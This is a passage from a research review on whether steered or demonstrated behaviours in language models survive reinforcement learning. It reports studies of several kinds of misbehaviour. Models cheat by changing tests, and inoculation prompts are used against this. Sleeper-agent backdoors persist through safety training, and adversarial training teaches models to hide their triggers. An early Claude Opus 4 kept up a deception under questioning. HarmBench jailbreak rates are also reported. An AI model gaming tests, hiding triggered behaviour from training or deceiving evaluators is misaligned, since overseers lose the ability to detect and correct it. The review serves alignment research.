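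Increasing the strength of the hallucination vector from 0 to 3 lowered the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The rate fell from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5-14B. Most of the drop came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96%, so at those strengths the vector changed refusal far more than the hallucination it was supposed to prevent.

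This may be partly because the training data itself damaged refusal. Without steering, Llama complied with 61% of the attacks after training on hallucinated answers, compared with 8% after training on sycophantic ones. The vector may mainly have prevented that damage.

The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, it raised attack success on HarmBench from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on another set of unsafe prompts fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench was unchanged, but compliance on the other set rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise. The hallucination results are less likely to be noise, because attack success fell by at least 39 points in all three models.

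### How inoculation prompting differs

Inoculation prompting uses a prompt instead of a vector to request the unwanted trait during training, and the developer removes that request before deployment. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes preventative steering as a variant of this method, but Grant and colleagues found several differences between the two.

Their inoculation prompts brought the gradient's component along the evil direction closer to zero without reversing its sign, and activations after training stayed close to the original model's. The prompts also made malicious answers easier to predict, whereas the vector at its usual strength didn't. When a model was already evil before the protected training, preventative steering reduced the trait but inoculation prompting did not. Other researchers have found that inoculation can reduce an existing trait, so this difference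 may depend on the setup.

The model may learn to show the trait only when the request is present. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, changing the system prompt between training and testing lowered the evil score further, which suggests that the behavior was partly tied to its context. Context can't be the whole explanation, though, because unrelated prompts and random vectors gave little protection.

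Inoculation may also weaken with longer training. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, the inoculated model scored 0.4 for evil after one training pass, but 48.9 in another comparison that apparently used three. The Anthropic post reports that more training sometimes reduced the protection.

### What should change under RL

When the vector stays on throughout RL, the steered model generates the answers, and the update makes its better answers more likely. The model isn't trained to imitate fixed answers, so training puts no general pressure on the weights to compensate for the vector.

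Suppose the vector raises the share of expert-style answers from 5% to 60%, which multiplies the odds of expert style by 28.5. If the vector's effect on the odds stays the same during RL, removing it afterward divides the odds by 28.5.

| What RL does to the steered model | Expert share, vector on | Expert share, vector removed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the style alone | 60% | 5% |
| Makes it more common | 80% | 12% |
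| Makes it less common | 40% | 2% |
| Returns it to the original share | 5% | 0.2% |

If the reward ignores style, the expected gradient on style is zero, and removing the steering vector after training restores roughly the original behavior. The preservation score P is then about zero, although the steered style was never in the weights for RL to overwrite. A developer who wanted the finished model to write for experts would still not get one that does.

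If the reward favors expert answers, RL strengthens the expert style in the weights, and some of it remains after the steering vector is removed. But most of the behavior can disappear, because the vector was producing much of it.

If the reward is highest for a particular amount of the style, the weights again learn to compensate for the vector. For example, graders might prefer moderately technical explanations and mark down more technical ones. In the one-number model, if the reward is highest at an output of 1 and the vector adds 1.5, RL drives b to −0.5, as supervised training does. Removing the vector then makes the explanations less technical than they were originally.

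A KL penalty can also create a target share of expert answers. If the reference policy is the unsteered model, the penalty pulls the steered policy back toward that model's 5%. When nothing else affects the style and training runs long enough, the weights cancel the vector completely (last row of the table). The model then looks like the original while the vector is on, and expert style almost disappears when it is turned off. A reference that includes the vector would instead help keep b near zero. In some training code, the reference is the same network with its trained adapter switched off, so which reference is used may depend on whether the steering hook stays active while the reference probabilities are computed.

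The rollouts and the update also need to use the same steering. Fast inference software may not run the steering hook, even if the training code does. The optimizer would then train a steered model on unsteered answers, which is the reverse of VSPO. If the reward ignores style, GRPO still creates no expected push on style, because the advantages in each group average to zero. But a method that imitates the correct answers would train the steered model to write in expert style only 5% of the time, so the weights would have to cancel the vector.

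### RL experiments that come close

No published experiment seems to keep a fixed trait vector on during both sampling and the update, train the weights with RL, and then remove the vector. Wu and Tang kept a hook on during rollouts but don't make clear whether it was also on during the update. Sinii and colleagues froze the weights and trained the vectors. Chen, Vyas and colleagues tested an RL method that uses a vector to score wrong answers by how much their activations resemble those of correct answers. The method adjusts the wrong answers' advantages based on that score but never adds a vector to the activations.

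Ward and colleagues used GRAFT to collect cheating behavior in a removable adapter. They group it with preventative steering because the adapter encourages the unwanted behavior during training and is removed afterward. They also include inoculation adapters in this group, which already contain the unwanted behavior when training begins. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compares these adapters with preventative steering in nine setups.

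Ward and colleagues' model cheated less often after they deleted the cheating adapter than it had before RL, which is what compensation would produce. However, they also trained the model separately with that adapter off, which could have reduced cheating directly.

Inoculation prompting in RL is the nearest comparison with more than one set of results. The prompt is present when the model writes its answers and when the optimizer computes the update, but not in the final evaluation. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models solve arithmetic puzzles with code and can cheat by changing the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated nearly 100% of the time while training with an inoculation prompt, but almost never after the prompt was removed.

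The simple model of one update could explain this, because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks as a behavior becomes nearly universal. If a prompt makes the model cheat 99% of the time, the push is only about a fifth as strong as when the model cheats 5% of the time. The push also doesn't grow during training, since there is hardly any honest behavior left to replace.

But a small increase in cheating during training can still have a large effect once the prompt is removed. Raising the cheating rate from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the odds of cheating by about ten. If the model originally cheated 5% of the time without the prompt, and the prompt's effect on the odds is constant, it will now cheat about 35% of the time without it. This change would be almost invisible during training, when the cheating rate rises by only 0.9 percentage points.

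Results on programming problems were less consistent. In RL runs with Qwen3-4B, published as a blog post, some inoculated models rarely cheated without the prompt, while others learned to cheat almost completely. The prompt that best prevented this cheating also reduced coding performance the most.

Inoculation can also limit how far bad behavior spreads beyond the rewarded task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the findings that models become more broadly misaligned when they learn to exploit rewards and that inoculation prompting reduces this misalignment. The results average four or five RL runs per condition. Fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents beforehand to give it a suitable belief did not work as inoculation, even though behavioral tests suggested that it had adopted the belief.

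*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested inoculation when RL directly rewarded misaligned answers. One group of models trained with prompts that described the assistant as misaligned. Another group learned about a "quarantine" mode before RL, then trained with prompts saying the conversation was in that mode. The two approaches limited misalignment about equally well when the models were given an ordinary prompt after training.

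These experiments make it plausible that RL can leave a behavior largely dependent on something the developer later removes, but they don't show that a vector would work the same way. A prompt is text that the model can interpret as a reason for its behavior, and in Grant and colleagues' supervised experiments, prompts and vectors affected the gradient differently.

### Leaving the vector on permanently

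If the steering vector will stay on permanently, compensation by the weights matters only if it changes the steered model's behavior. That should happen only when RL works against the style.

Chen, Vyas and colleagues used supervised learning to train a model with a steering vector on, and found that it was more accurate at test time when they removed the vector than when they left it on. They argue that the weights had learned what the vector didn't supply, so adding it again only disturbed the activations. But the vector acted on fixed reference answers during training and on the model's own text at test time. Always-on RL avoids that mismatch, because the model learns from answers it wrote with the vector on.

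Models can sometimes recover from steering without any change to their weights. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and mathematical tasks while steering them toward unrelated concepts. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of body positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question while the steering was still on.

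Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved in less than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Most of the experiments used directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features, but vectors built by contrasting texts gave a similar result, with improvement in 3.6% of answers.

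The model can detect an off-topic answer from the text alone, without detecting the vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it tried to correct course in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. About 95% of those attempts succeeded, compared with about half under steering, so the vector makes the problem harder to fix.

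The model's own corrections seem to help it stay on topic. After a restart, the rest of the steered answer scored 54.5 for relevance. When McKenzie and colleagues instead supplied an on-topic opening of the same length, the steered continuation scored 30.4, and with no opening it scored 8.7. The difference might come from the wording of the correction or from a change inside the network. Disabling 26 features associated with self-correction reduced restarts by a quarter.

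RL could plausibly strengthen this resistance if it rewards correct answers while the vector is on, because recovered answers would tend to earn more reward than answers that stayed off topic. Assuming a recovery rate of 3.8% on every question, about 46% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one recovery for RL to reinforce, as would about 92% of groups of 64.

More restarts wouldn't necessarily mean better recovery. When McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track whenever it noticed itself drifting, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, but each was about as likely to succeed as before. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts without improving their success rate. However, they didn't train the model with steering on. Unlike their fine-tuning, RL would reinforce successful restarts more than failed ones.

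RL might also change the weights so that the vector no longer pulls the model off topic, which would be more efficient than writing an off-topic opening and correcting it. Turning the vector off would help distinguish these outcomes. A model that had only learned to restart should then answer normally, while one whose weights had canceled the vector might be pushed in the opposite direction.

If the expert-style vector leaves accuracy unchanged, the model should develop neither form of resistance. But if the vector is strong enough to hurt accuracy, the reward favors any change that weakens its effect. The style is therefore more likely to survive RL at a moderate steering strength than at one chosen to make it as pronounced as possible.

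## Behaviors taught by demonstration before RL begins

Most of the evidence on behaviors that are in the weights before RL starts (arrangement 4) comes from the standard recipe, in which a model learns the behavior through SFT on demonstrations and is then trained with RL. Glass and colleagues instead edited steering directions into weight matrices and then applied RLHF.

### Imitate first, then optimize

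Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL change a model's parameters in similar ways. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) expresses both updates as the gradient of a text's log-probability multiplied by a weight. In RL, the weight depends on the advantage, while in SFT it is always 1. SFT therefore makes every token of a demonstration more likely, including phrasing that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. RL then rewards that phrasing only if it correlates with success.

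Developers start with imitation because RL can reinforce only what the policy sometimes does. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, work out what this means for one GRPO update. If a fraction c of the answers in a group are correct, the gradient is

√(c(1 − c)) × (mean gradient of the correct answers − mean gradient of the wrong answers)

where each gradient is that of the answer's log-probability. The factor in front is 0.5 when 16 of 32 answers are correct, 0.17 when one is correct and zero when none are. Demonstrations can get a model from no correct answers to a few, which is enough for RL to start working.

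### A taught style under a reward for correct answers

The closest thing to a test of the expert-style model is a baseline in which Zhang and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B a style through SFT and then ran GRPO. The SFT stage made two passes over about 200 teacher-written answers, the same number used for the steering vector. GRPO then ran for 100 steps. Zhang and colleagues describe this stage as optimizing the task reward, so it rewarded correct answers but not style.

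They ran the recipe in both directions, once with expert demonstrations and once with elementary ones. The table gives the expertise scores.

| Training | MMLU-Pro, taught expert | MMLU-Pro, taught elementary | MATH, taught expert | MATH, taught elementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 26.3 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| SFT | 45.0 | 21.4 | 43.1 | 22.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 29.1 | 28.0 | 38.1 | 24.8 |

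The difference between the two taught models is more informative than either score alone, because it cancels any change in style that RL would have caused anyway. On MMLU-Pro, the models were 23.6 points apart after SFT but only 1.1 points apart after GRPO, so the difference had almost disappeared. On MATH, it shrank from 20.7 points to 13.3, so about two thirds of it remained.

Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the benchmarks differ. RL pulled both models back toward roughly the way Qwen3-4B writes without style training. The elementary model's score rose from 21.4 to 28.0, slightly above the original model's. That rise counts against the obvious explanation, which is that expert style lowers accuracy on MMLU-Pro, perhaps because experts skip steps that a small model needs. If that were the reason, RL should have left the elementary model alone or made it more elementary.

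Another guess is that RL changed the model more on MMLU-Pro because the model had more to learn there, but only the expert runs fit this. In those runs, accuracy rose by 5.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.2 on MATH. In the elementary runs, accuracy rose less on MMLU-Pro (2.6 points) than on MATH (3.1), yet the style disappeared on MMLU-Pro and partly survived on MATH.

A KL penalty toward the original Qwen3-4B would pull both styles back toward that model's on both benchmarks, so it could explain the difference only if something on MATH counteracted it.

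The explanation that fits best is that the model reasons more reliably in its own style than in either taught style, and that this matters more on MMLU-Pro. That benchmark covers many subjects, so 200 demonstrations cover each one thinly. In an unfamiliar subject, the SFT model may sometimes fall back on its own style, and if those answers are correct more often, RL will favor them. MATH questions are more alike, so the taught style may work about as well there as the original. This is a guess. With one figure per condition and no error bars, some of the difference may also be noise. Anyone with the SFT checkpoints could test this explanation by sampling many answers to each question and comparing how often the more expert and less expert answers are correct.

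A developer could also keep using the demonstrations during RL. Huang, Cheng and colleagues take the opening of a demonstration, let the model finish it and score the result in a group with ordinary rollouts. The openings start long and tend to get shorter during training. Within an opening, only the tokens the model is most uncertain about affect the update, which keeps the demonstration text from dominating it. On math problems this gave higher accuracy than SFT followed by RL. The method would keep expert-style text in every group, but an expert opening gains probability only if the finished answer scores above the group's average.

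### What a demonstration carries besides the style

The same experiment shows why SFT is an imperfect substitute for a steering vector. Before any RL, the expert demonstrations raised MMLU-Pro accuracy from 44.0% to 66.3%, and the elementary ones raised it to 64.9%. So both sets taught the model something they had in common, such as how to work through the questions or present an answer. A steering vector built from matched pairs cancels most of what the two versions share.

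SFT also adjusts many weight matrices at once, and its effect depends on the prompt, while a steering vector stored as a bias adds the same offset on every prompt. In principle, RL could cancel that offset by learning the opposite one, whereas undoing SFT might take many small changes. But because the bias also applies to prompts unlike any demonstration, the behavior it installs may be more consistent when RL begins.

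Findings about the role of the reward carry over better to activation steering, because the reward for a behavior doesn't depend on how the behavior got into the model. Demonstration experiments are therefore a fair guide to which behaviors can persist under a given reward, but they don't reliably show how quickly a steering vector's effect would fade.

### Habits that survive because they help

RL strengthened some taught habits in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025). The experiment used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started at a similar level, but after 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

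Before RL, Qwen already showed some useful behaviors that Llama lacked, especially checking intermediate results and backtracking from approaches that weren't working. Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that displayed chosen behaviors, fine-tuned Llama on them and ran the same RL again. When the examples included backtracking, Llama performed as well as Qwen after RL.

In one control, Llama was trained on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text as long as the real examples. It improved no more than usual and finished at about 30% to 35%, so extra length doesn't explain the gains from the real examples. In another, every example displayed the right habits but reached a wrong answer, and Llama did as well as it did with correct examples. The gains came from the pattern of reasoning, which makes this case more like steering than most SFT is.

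Gandhi and colleagues used one set of examples to teach four habits: checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. During RL, checking and backtracking became more common, while setting subgoals and working backward declined. But setting subgoals and working backward each persisted through RL when backtracking was the only other habit taught.

So the same habit, in the same game with the same reward, can survive or fade depending on what else the model has learned. This would make sense because the training method scores answers against one another. If checking already gives most of the benefit of subgoals, answers with subgoals no longer score much better than the rest, though the experiment doesn't establish that this happened. For the expert-style model, a test with one competing style may therefore not predict the outcome with several.

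Gandhi and colleagues also found that the way Qwen checked its answers changed during RL. Early on, it wrote out its checks, with remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another, without comment, until one worked. Counting checking phrases would have suggested that the model had stopped checking, although it was still rejecting wrong answers. A style is easier to measure in this respect, because it is gone once it no longer shows in the text.

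Demonstrations aren't always necessary. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives examples of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct checking its work and backtracking after PPO with no SFT beforehand. An instruction-tuned model of that size probably did both occasionally already, so RL probably only needed to make them more frequent. Gandhi and colleagues also taught Llama-3.2-3B these habits without Countdown examples, by continuing its pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text selected because it contained them. The habits stayed frequent throughout RL.

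### Behavior Injection

Cen and colleagues wrote useful habits into the demonstrations themselves. Their problems consist of quantities that depend on one another, so a program can tell at each point which quantities the model has enough information to calculate. They used this to add three habits to ordinary worked solutions:

- doing one arithmetic operation at a time and writing down the intermediate result;
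- restating the relevant facts before a calculation;
- starting on a quantity that can't be calculated yet, noticing this and going back.

They used the arithmetic habit at every step and inserted each of the others with 10% probability. After SFT, every model went through the same GRPO training, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. The table shows percent accuracy on test problems of the kind used for RL.

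| Model and problems | Ordinary examples, after SFT | Ordinary examples, after RL | Added habits, after SFT | Added habits, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, word problems | 40.2 | 46.2 | 44.8 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, word problems | 38.0 | 57.2 | 59.2 | 89.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, word problems | 29.6 | 31.0 | 40.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 13.6 | 37.8 | 2.2 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic | 12.6 | 27.8 | 6.0 | 47.6 |

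In the arithmetic rows, the models with added habits were less accurate than those without them before RL and much more accurate after it, so accuracy after SFT is a poor guide to how much a model will gain from RL.

These accuracy results show that the habits made RL more productive, but not how often the finished models used them. There is a hint in another comparison, where Cen and colleagues varied how often they inserted the restating and going-back habits. Leaving the habits out lowered the final accuracy, but the choice among nonzero rates made little difference. One would expect this if RL raises a helpful habit to whatever rate works best, because the starting rate then shouldn't matter much as long as it isn't zero. RL would not correct the rate of a habit that doesn't affect success.

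More mixed groups of right and wrong answers can't be the whole reason for the gains. Cen and colleagues tried selecting questions that the ordinary SFT model got right between one and seven times out of eight. RL on those questions did no better than RL on the unselected ones. They attribute much of the remaining benefit to a quantity they call co-influence:

K = ⟨gradient of log π(answer 1), gradient of log π(answer 2)⟩

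K is the inner product of the gradients for two answers, which can belong to different questions. When K is large and positive, an update that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely. When K is near zero, training on one answer has little effect on the other. With the added habits, an update on one question had a larger estimated benefit for other questions. K also measures the kind of spillover that could make a change in style learned on algebra questions appear in answers about history.

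### When one format crowds out the others

Models also pick up habits in pretraining that nobody chose individually. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch so that they would know exactly which formats each model had seen. The data included math problems with solutions written in code, from TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, and in ordinary language, from OpenMathInstruct2. The two code collections each had their own recognizable layout. The researchers then ran RL on grade-school word problems, rewarding only correct answers, and tracked the format of the answers.

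In every mixture tested, the model settled on one format and nearly abandoned the others, usually within the first pass through the data. One model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. It soon wrote mostly in the TinyGSM format, which was less common at first but more accurate for models of that size.

The odds rule predicts a much smaller change. Even with a very weak KL penalty, TinyGSM's answers would have to be correct about 42 times as often as its rival's for the ratio between them to go from 28:62 to 95:5. No plausible difference in accuracy is that large. The result looks more like the case in which a policy can change its format much more easily than its accuracy, so a format with a modest advantage takes over.

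RL didn't always converge on the more accurate format. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began RL with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. But this time it converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended with lower accuracy than the model trained on the original amount. Neither the formats' starting shares nor their starting success rates predicted that outcome. The result also depended on model size, since a model with a billion parameters came to favor ordinary language, while a smaller one trained on the same data converged on TinyGSM.

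RL may not preserve a style even if the style makes no difference to success. Zhao and colleagues pretrained a model on TinyGSM alone and tracked small details of its answers during RL. The model began with a mixture of single and double quotation marks around the description at the top of each program, but by the end it consistently used one kind. The choice probably doesn't affect whether a program gives the right answer, so that kind probably took over either by chance or because it was slightly more common in the answers that RL reinforced.

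With a stronger KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001), the model still answered mostly in the TinyGSM style but kept writing some answers in ordinary language, and its accuracy was about the same. A developer who wants to protect a neutral style might therefore be able to use a stronger penalty than usual without losing much accuracy, provided the reference policy has the style.

### Why a narrow start is a poor one

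If demonstrations teach a model only one behavior, RL has no alternatives to compare it with. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, which is about robot control, where SFT is called behavioral cloning. In their simplest setting, the cloned policy chooses each action as often as the demonstrator did in each situation, so actions that happen to be missing from the data get zero probability.

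They call a policy's coverage γ if, in every situation, it takes each action at least γ times as often as the demonstrator does:

π(action) ≥ γ · π_demonstrator(action)

With too few demonstrations, coverage can provably fail so badly that RL can't recover. On some tasks, for at least half of the possible sets of demonstrations, no policy limited to the cloned policy's actions can closely match the demonstrator. More practice doesn't help, because the robot never tries the missing action.

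Their remedy is to be less certain where the data are thin. Out of A possible actions, one that the demonstrator chose n times in N examples gets the probability

(n + 1) / (N + A)

Suppose there are four actions and the demonstrator chose the same one in all three examples. Cloning gives that action a probability of 100%, while this formula gives it 57% and each of the others 14%. After 300 such examples, the formula gives it 99%. Wagenmaker and colleagues mix a small share of this cautious policy into the cloned one. They prove that the mixture performs about as well as cloning before RL. They also prove that it covers the demonstrator's actions far better than a policy with uniform random noise that has the same performance guarantee.

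In simulated manipulation tasks, each policy made 1,000 practice attempts. A second network was then trained to rate the policy's actions, and the robot used it to pick the best of several sampled actions. The robot lifted an object successfully 74% of the time with the cautious start and 59% with ordinary cloning. It fitted a square part 52% of the time with the cautious start and 45% with ordinary cloning. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere captured some of the benefit, and on the task with a can it did slightly better than the cautious start, at 78% against 75%.

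A language model never gives a possible token a probability of exactly zero, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. But the effect is similar in practice, because an approach with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 2% of groups of 16 rollouts.

Narrowness that hurts learning can also protect a behavior, because RL pushes less on a style as the style becomes nearly universal in the model's outputs. Training a model until it nearly always used expert style would make that style hard for RL to remove, but would also make it hard to discover through RL that plainer reasoning works better. The SFT models of Zhang and colleagues evidently weren't that narrow, since 100 steps were enough to change their style.

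The starting point also matters when RL controls the steering itself. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) kept a robot model's weights fixed and trained a small controller to adjust the steering strength at each moment, for example to make the arm move faster. The reward combined speed with task success. They started the controller from the steering coefficients of a conventional feedback controller, which corrects the arm in proportion to its current and past errors. With this start, the robot completed 75% of its tasks and scored 2.48 for fast movement, compared with 65% and 2.28 when RL began from random settings.

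The controller's good start did not guarantee that it would still speed up the arm much after RL. Averaged over the four sets of simulated tasks, the arm moved at 14.2 cm/s both without steering and under the trained controller, while success rose from 71% to 76%. RL seems to have raised the success rate but lost most of the extra speed, even though the reward included speed. On a different benchmark, success and speed both improved, with speed rising from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s. The robot model itself never changed, so these results don't show what RL would do to a behavior stored in its weights.

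### Behaviors that depend on a trigger

The best-known case of a taught behavior surviving RL is the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally unless a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to do something harmful. The behavior persisted through SFT, RLHF and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that bring out bad behavior and training the model against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

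RL can still remove a behavior that the weights already contain. In the VSPO baseline, it removed a taught style in 100 steps. Whether a behavior survives likely depends on whether it appears during RL. If no RL prompt contains the trigger, the harmful behavior never appears in the model's rollouts, so the reward can't penalize it. Only spillover from other prompts could weaken it, and the co-influence between triggered and ordinary prompts may be near zero if the model has learned to treat them differently. If the trigger did appear in the RL prompts and the reward penalized the result, there would be no special reason to expect the behavior to last.

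The more recent RL runs with inoculation prompts fit this account, because training with the prompt often had little effect on behavior without it. The exceptions among the programming runs show that this separation doesn't always happen. The survey also mentions a later observation by Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when testers asked follow-up questions. Persistence within a conversation is only weak evidence about persistence through training.

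A developer could use the same effect to protect a wanted behavior. Suppose SFT teaches expert style only for users who say they are specialists, and RL then trains on math problems with no such introduction. The style should survive much as a hidden trigger does, because the reward never acts on it directly. A steering vector stored as a bias lacks this protection because it acts on every prompt, so its effects are exposed to the reward in every rollout.

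## Which weights RL changes and what it leaves in place

In the VSPO baseline, GRPO removed most of the expert style that Qwen3-4B had learned from demonstrations, at least on MMLU-Pro. RL might have dismantled whatever produced the style inside the network, or it might have left those parts intact and added a small change that keeps them inactive. The difference matters because an inactive behavior is easy to bring back, whether or not the developer wants it.

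### A thin wrapper over an old ability

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studies supervised fine-tuning in small transformers whose abilities were known exactly. In the main experiment, a model learned to count letters in a string, mostly the letter "a", and was then fine-tuned to count only "b". In some fine-tuning datasets, every string had one more "b" than "a", so the model could count the a's and add one to get the right answer.

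Fine-tuning often left the old ability in place and added a small correction on top, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. The model answered as if it could no longer count a's, but three tests suggested that it still could.

After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting the 5 to 15 neurons whose removal most improved the counting of a's restored the old ability, while accuracy on the new task fell. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, could also still recover the number of a's. This is weaker evidence, since a probe can pick up information that the network no longer uses.

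Third, they retrained the models to count a's. The models recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps if b's had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 steps if b's had been rare. A comparison model that had only ever counted b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

They repeated the relearning test with models that write short stories, which they had fine-tuned to stop using plot twists. In two cases, fine-tuning had cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%. Thirty steps of retraining raised it to 56% in one and 44% in the other, compared with 31% for a model that also started at 12% but had never seen a twist. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories. If so, the difference between 44% and 31% is two stories. The training loss is firmer evidence. Within 300 steps, the fine-tuned models reached a loss on twist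 stories that the comparison models never reached.

Models stopped showing the old ability soonest when they had seen few b's in pretraining and the shortcut was available. The probe did worse, a sign of damage to the ability itself, only in models that had seen few b's and only with a high learning rate (a tenth of the pretraining rate rather than a hundredth). In a transformer that Jain and colleagues compiled from a hand-written program, attention moved away from the a's only when the learning rate was high and there was no shortcut.

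RL tends to use lower learning rates than supervised fine-tuning, so it may be even less likely to destroy an ability. But that doesn't protect a steered behavior. Qwen3-4B could already write for experts before steering, which only made it do so more often. This added tendency is much like a wrapper, and storing the vector in a single bias makes the wrapper about as thin as possible. RL could remove it with a small change and leave the ability to write for experts intact.

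### How a model became less toxic with its toxic parts intact

The clearest worked example of bypassing comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a relative of RL that doesn't sample rollouts during training. Its data are fixed pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y₊ and a rejected one y₋, and its loss is

−log sigmoid( β · log[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β · log[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)] )

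Minimizing the DPO loss makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference policy. In theory, DPO has the same optimum as RL with a KL penalty, but the model learns from a fixed set of texts instead of its own latest answers.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small older model, less toxic. They looked for toxicity in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Every neuron there has a key vector k and a value vector m, and the layer adds this to the residual stream x:

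sum over neurons of σ(k · x) · m

The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to the current text, the value is the vector the neuron writes, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and searched for value vectors pointing in the probe's direction. Several of these promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations, which is ordinary steering, lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, while DPO lowered it to 0.208.

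DPO hardly changed the model's weights, including the toxic value vectors. Each weight vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the toxic neurons activated less, because tiny changes across many earlier layers had together moved the residual stream away from those neurons' keys.

Changes that small can matter if they all push a neuron's output in the same direction. Suppose a neuron has 4,096 inputs of equal size and weights of 0.02 with random signs. The terms mostly cancel, so its typical output is 0.02 × √4,096, or 1.28 times the input size. If each weight then changes by 1% in the direction that raises the output, the changes add 0.0002 × 4,096, or 0.82 times the input size. That is almost two thirds of the typical output, although the old and new weights have a cosine similarity of 0.99995.

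To show that the toxic neurons still worked, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven of them by ten. Toxicity went back up to 0.458. They conclude that DPO bypassed the toxic parts of the network without removing them. DPO overwrote much of the toxicity in the model's output but left most of what produces toxic text in the weights.

The test with the seven neurons doesn't show that their weaker responses caused the drop in toxicity, because a tenfold boost might have made the original GPT-2 more toxic too. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a follow-up co-written by Lee, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in the original model by setting the responses of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. They scored toxicity with a different classifier, so their scores for GPT-2 don't match the earlier ones.

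| | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| With the 256 toxic neurons set to post-DPO values | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| With all neurons that moved away from toxicity set to post-DPO values | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and 2.5% in Gemma. The rest comes from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. DPO shifted slightly more than half of these neurons away from toxicity and the others toward it. Copying only the shifts away from toxicity had a larger effect than DPO in two of the four models, because it left out the opposing shifts.

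The toxic parts survived, but the bypass was spread much more widely than the first study suggested. A developer who checked only the few neurons most closely aligned with a steering vector could miss most of training's effect on the behavior.

Shifting the residual stream can stop a toxic neuron from activating, but it can't turn off a steering vector stored as a bias. To remove the vector's effect without changing the bias, RL has to produce an opposite offset elsewhere or make later layers less sensitive to the vector.

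### How much of the network RL changes

DPO on a small model is only partial evidence about RL. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing published models before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94% of the weights, while RL and related methods changed roughly 5% to 30%. The figures near 5% are for DPO and KTO, a similar method. In models trained on their own rollouts, the share ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero to 31.5% for a DeepSeekMath model.

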